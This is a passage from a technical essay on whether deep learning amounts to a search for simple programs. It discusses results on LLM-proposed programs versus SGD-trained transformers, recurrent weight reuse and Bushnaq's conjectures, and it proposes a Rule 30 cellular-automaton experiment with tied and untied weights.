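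Macfarlane and colleagues tested a system that trained on moving a sequence by one to five places and then had to move it by six to ten. Its first guess was never right, but they report that gradient search achieved strong accuracy on this and other tests where competing methods failed. However, the system runs each instruction once and in order, so its programs have no loops or branches and don't need a softened pointer. Although the same network executes every instruction, which is a program-like form of reuse, the sequence of instructions resembles a circuit.

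No experiment in this group compares circuits and looping programs that have the same spare capacity. The results are consistent with softened pointers being a major obstacle but don't isolate the cause.

### When a language model proposes the programs

A search over programs can succeed with very few examples, but trying every program takes far too long. Even with an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10^20 strings of length 20. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, let a language model choose which programs to try. They showed GPT-5-Thinking 100 labelled examples, asked for up to five Python programs, and kept the one that did best on 100 further examples. They compared this with three transformers of one to two billion weights, trained from scratch by SGD on the same 200 examples.

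| Task, with inputs of length 100 | Best transformer trained by SGD | Language model's program |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten unknown bits | 51.3% | 100% |
| Parity after applying a cellular automaton | 50.2% | 100% |
| Is the number prime? | 58.8% | 100% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 56.0% | 80.6% |
| A bit computed with the SHA-256 hash function | 51.0% | 50.1% |

SGD failed to generalise on parity even with more data. A smaller transformer fitted 100,000 examples of ten-bit parity perfectly but did no better than chance on new inputs.

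Circuit size can't explain the pattern, because SGD did even worse on ten-bit parity, which needs only nine gates, than on primality. Primality looks like the ideal case for programs because the Miller–Rabin test, which the language model proposed, is only a few lines long, while its obvious circuit for 100-digit numbers has hundreds of millions of gates. Each number takes about 333 bits, and the test needs hundreds of multiplications, each of which takes over half a million gates by the schoolbook method.

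The language model also had an advantage unrelated to its search method, since it was trained on a great deal of code that almost certainly included the Miller–Rabin test. That model was itself produced by gradient descent, so gradient descent can evidently build a system that searches programs well, although not from 200 examples.

Singhal and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of examples SGD needs to learn parity, but the bound weakens as the gradients become more precise. For the parity of ten bits out of 100, it is proportional to 4.2 million divided by 2^b, where b is the number of bits used to store each gradient value. At 32 bits, that quotient is far below one, so the theorem doesn't explain the failures in the table.

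### Is deep learning a form of program synthesis?

Zachary Furman argues in *Deep learning as program synthesis* that training succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. His evidence comes mainly from studies of what networks compute internally. A transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 first memorised its examples. After much longer training, it learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them as angles, and only then could it add pairs it had not seen in training. In an image classifier, researchers traced a dog-head detector to simpler detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

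These examples show that networks can build answers out of reusable parts, but the parts form circuits. Furman uses "program" to mean anything composed of simple pieces that each read only a few inputs, and he notes that for discrete values this gives Boolean circuits. Much of the apparent disagreement with the circuit-prior hypothesis is therefore about terminology.

A commenter pointed out that a single Boolean circuit can't do everything a program can, because it accepts only one input length. Furman agreed that the right comparison is with a uniform family of circuits, in which one program generates the circuit for every length. To handle inputs longer than any it has seen, a network must also learn that program. Neither the dog-head detector nor a network that adds two numbers modulo 113 gives evidence that networks do this.

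Furman identifies two problems for his account to solve. One is defining which program a network represents. Two networks can compute the same function by different methods, so the function alone doesn't determine the program. Dividing the weight space into a region for each program doesn't work either. If we gradually change the weights of a network that uses some subroutine until they match those of one that doesn't, the network's behaviour changes smoothly, and there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears.

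The other problem is explaining how gradient descent finds simple programs when every known general method of searching for them takes exponential time. Furman suggests that programs with shared structure may lie close together in weight space, with simpler ones on the way to more complex ones, so gradient descent could build a program piece by piece. He calls this idea speculative. It resembles the low-hanging fruit account and would also explain why training finds circuits whose parts are useful on their own.

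He also accepts that this search can't always succeed. Some short, fast programs compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. SGD can't learn these functions in a reasonable time, because a network that predicted their outputs could efficiently distinguish them from random ones. This limit applies to every efficient learner, which is consistent with both methods failing on SHA-256. A Bayesian learner with unlimited time could learn pseudorandom functions from few examples, whether its prior favoured small circuits or short programs.

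### Networks that reuse their weights

Recurrent networks are closer to programs because they apply the same weights at every step. Running one for T steps is equivalent to running a feedforward network with T identical layers. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) reuses softened logic gates in the same way. The number of steps can grow with the input, but the order of operations is fixed, so these networks have a loop but no instruction pointer.

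In experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues, LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, learned the parity of all 40 bits but not the parity of four of them. This is the best evidence that reuse changes what networks learn. A preference for short loops explains the result much better than a preference for small circuits.

Reusing a weight at every step makes it harder to train, because its gradient adds up its effects at all the steps. Over 100 steps, a signal multiplied by 0.9 at each step shrinks by a factor of about 38,000, and one multiplied by 1.1 grows by a factor of about 14,000. Gaunt and colleagues scaled down large gradients for this reason.

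A transformer that answers immediately applies a fixed number of layers, much like a circuit. If it writes out reasoning steps first, it applies the same weights again for each new word, with the earlier words as part of its input. The text acts as memory, and a harder problem can take more steps. Training on written solutions also provides a target for every step, so the gradient doesn't have to pass back through the whole calculation.

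### Bushnaq's two conjectures

In Goodfire's post, Bushnaq asks whether Bayesian learning over a network's weights is nearly equivalent to Bayesian learning over programs with limited time and memory. He splits the question into two conjectures, each comparing total log loss over m examples.

According to the conjecture he thinks is roughly true, programs can match networks. For any weight setting w*,

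program learner's loss ≤ C(w*) + (length of a program that simulates the network) + m·(small errors) + loss of w*,

where C(w*) is the cost in bits of picking out w* in weight space, as in his volume bound. The reasoning is that a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network to whatever precision is needed.

The reverse conjecture is that networks can match programs. For any program p that runs within the limits,

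network learner's loss ≤ (length of p) + (cost of building a computer in the weights) + m·(small error) + loss of p.

If both held, replacing programs with networks would matter little more than changing the programming language. Bushnaq thinks the reverse conjecture is false in general, because many architectures can't simulate a computer. For example, his definition of a network includes a family of polynomials. An ordinary feedforward network also has a fixed number of layers, so its size limits how long it can run a program.

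Recurrent networks and transformers that write out reasoning steps are better candidates because they can simulate a computer with limited time and memory. This ability wasn't enough for a proof, although Bushnaq had expected it to be, because the weights that a program doesn't use must not interfere with it, whatever their values. His attempts to prevent interference kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than one. With a factor of two, a 100-bit program would need 200 bits, and the network's prior would favour short programs much more strongly than the program prior does.

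Even a proof of both conjectures would apply only to Bayesian learners. It wouldn't show that gradient descent can find the weights that simulate a short program.

### A test with tied and untied weights

To separate the effect of reusing weights from the effect of softening a pointer, researchers could train networks on functions that have short programs but large circuits. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

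A cellular automaton is a convenient source of functions. It updates a row of bits by applying the same rule to each bit and its two neighbours. In the automaton called Rule 30, the new value is

left neighbour XOR (the bit itself OR right neighbour),

which takes two gates. Let the target be the middle bit after T steps, which depends on 2T + 1 input bits. The obvious circuit applies the rule in T² places and has 2T² gates. The program needs only the rule, one of 256, and the number of steps. For T = 4, that means 32 gates but only about ten bits to specify the program, once the learner knows it is looking for an automaton.

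For comparison, we create "varied" targets with the same wiring. In each of the T² places, we choose at random whether to negate each input to the OR. If we don't count negations as gates, the obvious circuit still has 2T² gates. But describing the choices takes up to 2T² bits, or 32 for T = 4, so most varied targets have no program as short as Rule 30's. We keep only those whose total influence is close to that of the Rule 30 target. We can look up exact circuit sizes for T = 2, where both kinds of target have five input bits, but we know only upper limits for larger T.

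We then place a small network at each of the T² places, connected in the same pattern as the target. In the tied version, all the small networks share one set of weights, while in the untied version each has its own. We train both versions on random subsets of the truth table, and record how often they fit the training rows and how many rows they need to predict the rest.

We can work out the Bayesian prediction by treating each small network's output as a bit and supposing that random weights give Rule 30 once in 100 draws. The tied version then computes the T = 4 target with a probability of at least 1/100, so a Bayesian learner makes at most six mistakes. The untied version computes the target if all 16 small networks compute Rule 30, which has a probability of 10^(−32). If we count only that way of computing the target, the limit is 106 mistakes.

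If gradient descent behaves like Bayesian sampling, it should need fewer examples with tied weights, because tying them improves the prior. If it often fails to fit the training rows with tied weights but succeeds with untied ones, tying them has made the search harder. That would support the argument that tied weights are an obstacle because each update to them changes every iteration at once.

The untied networks can compute both Rule 30 and the varied targets. If they learn Rule 30 from fewer examples, training favours repeated structure that the architecture doesn't impose. If they need the same number for both, the number of examples needed in ordinary training depends on the size or shape of the circuit and not on the length of the program. The networks' starting weights should be independent, because identical copies would make Rule 30 easier to learn.

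Finally, we add an instruction pointer to the tied network. The network now has to choose between two rules at each step, based on the value of one bit, and learn when to stop. We soften both choices and use target functions that require them. If training worked with tied weights but fails with the pointer, the difficulty lies in blending execution paths. We should repeat this with several spare copies of each rule, because the circuits that gradient descent couldn't learn in *TerpreT* became easier to learn with spare gates.
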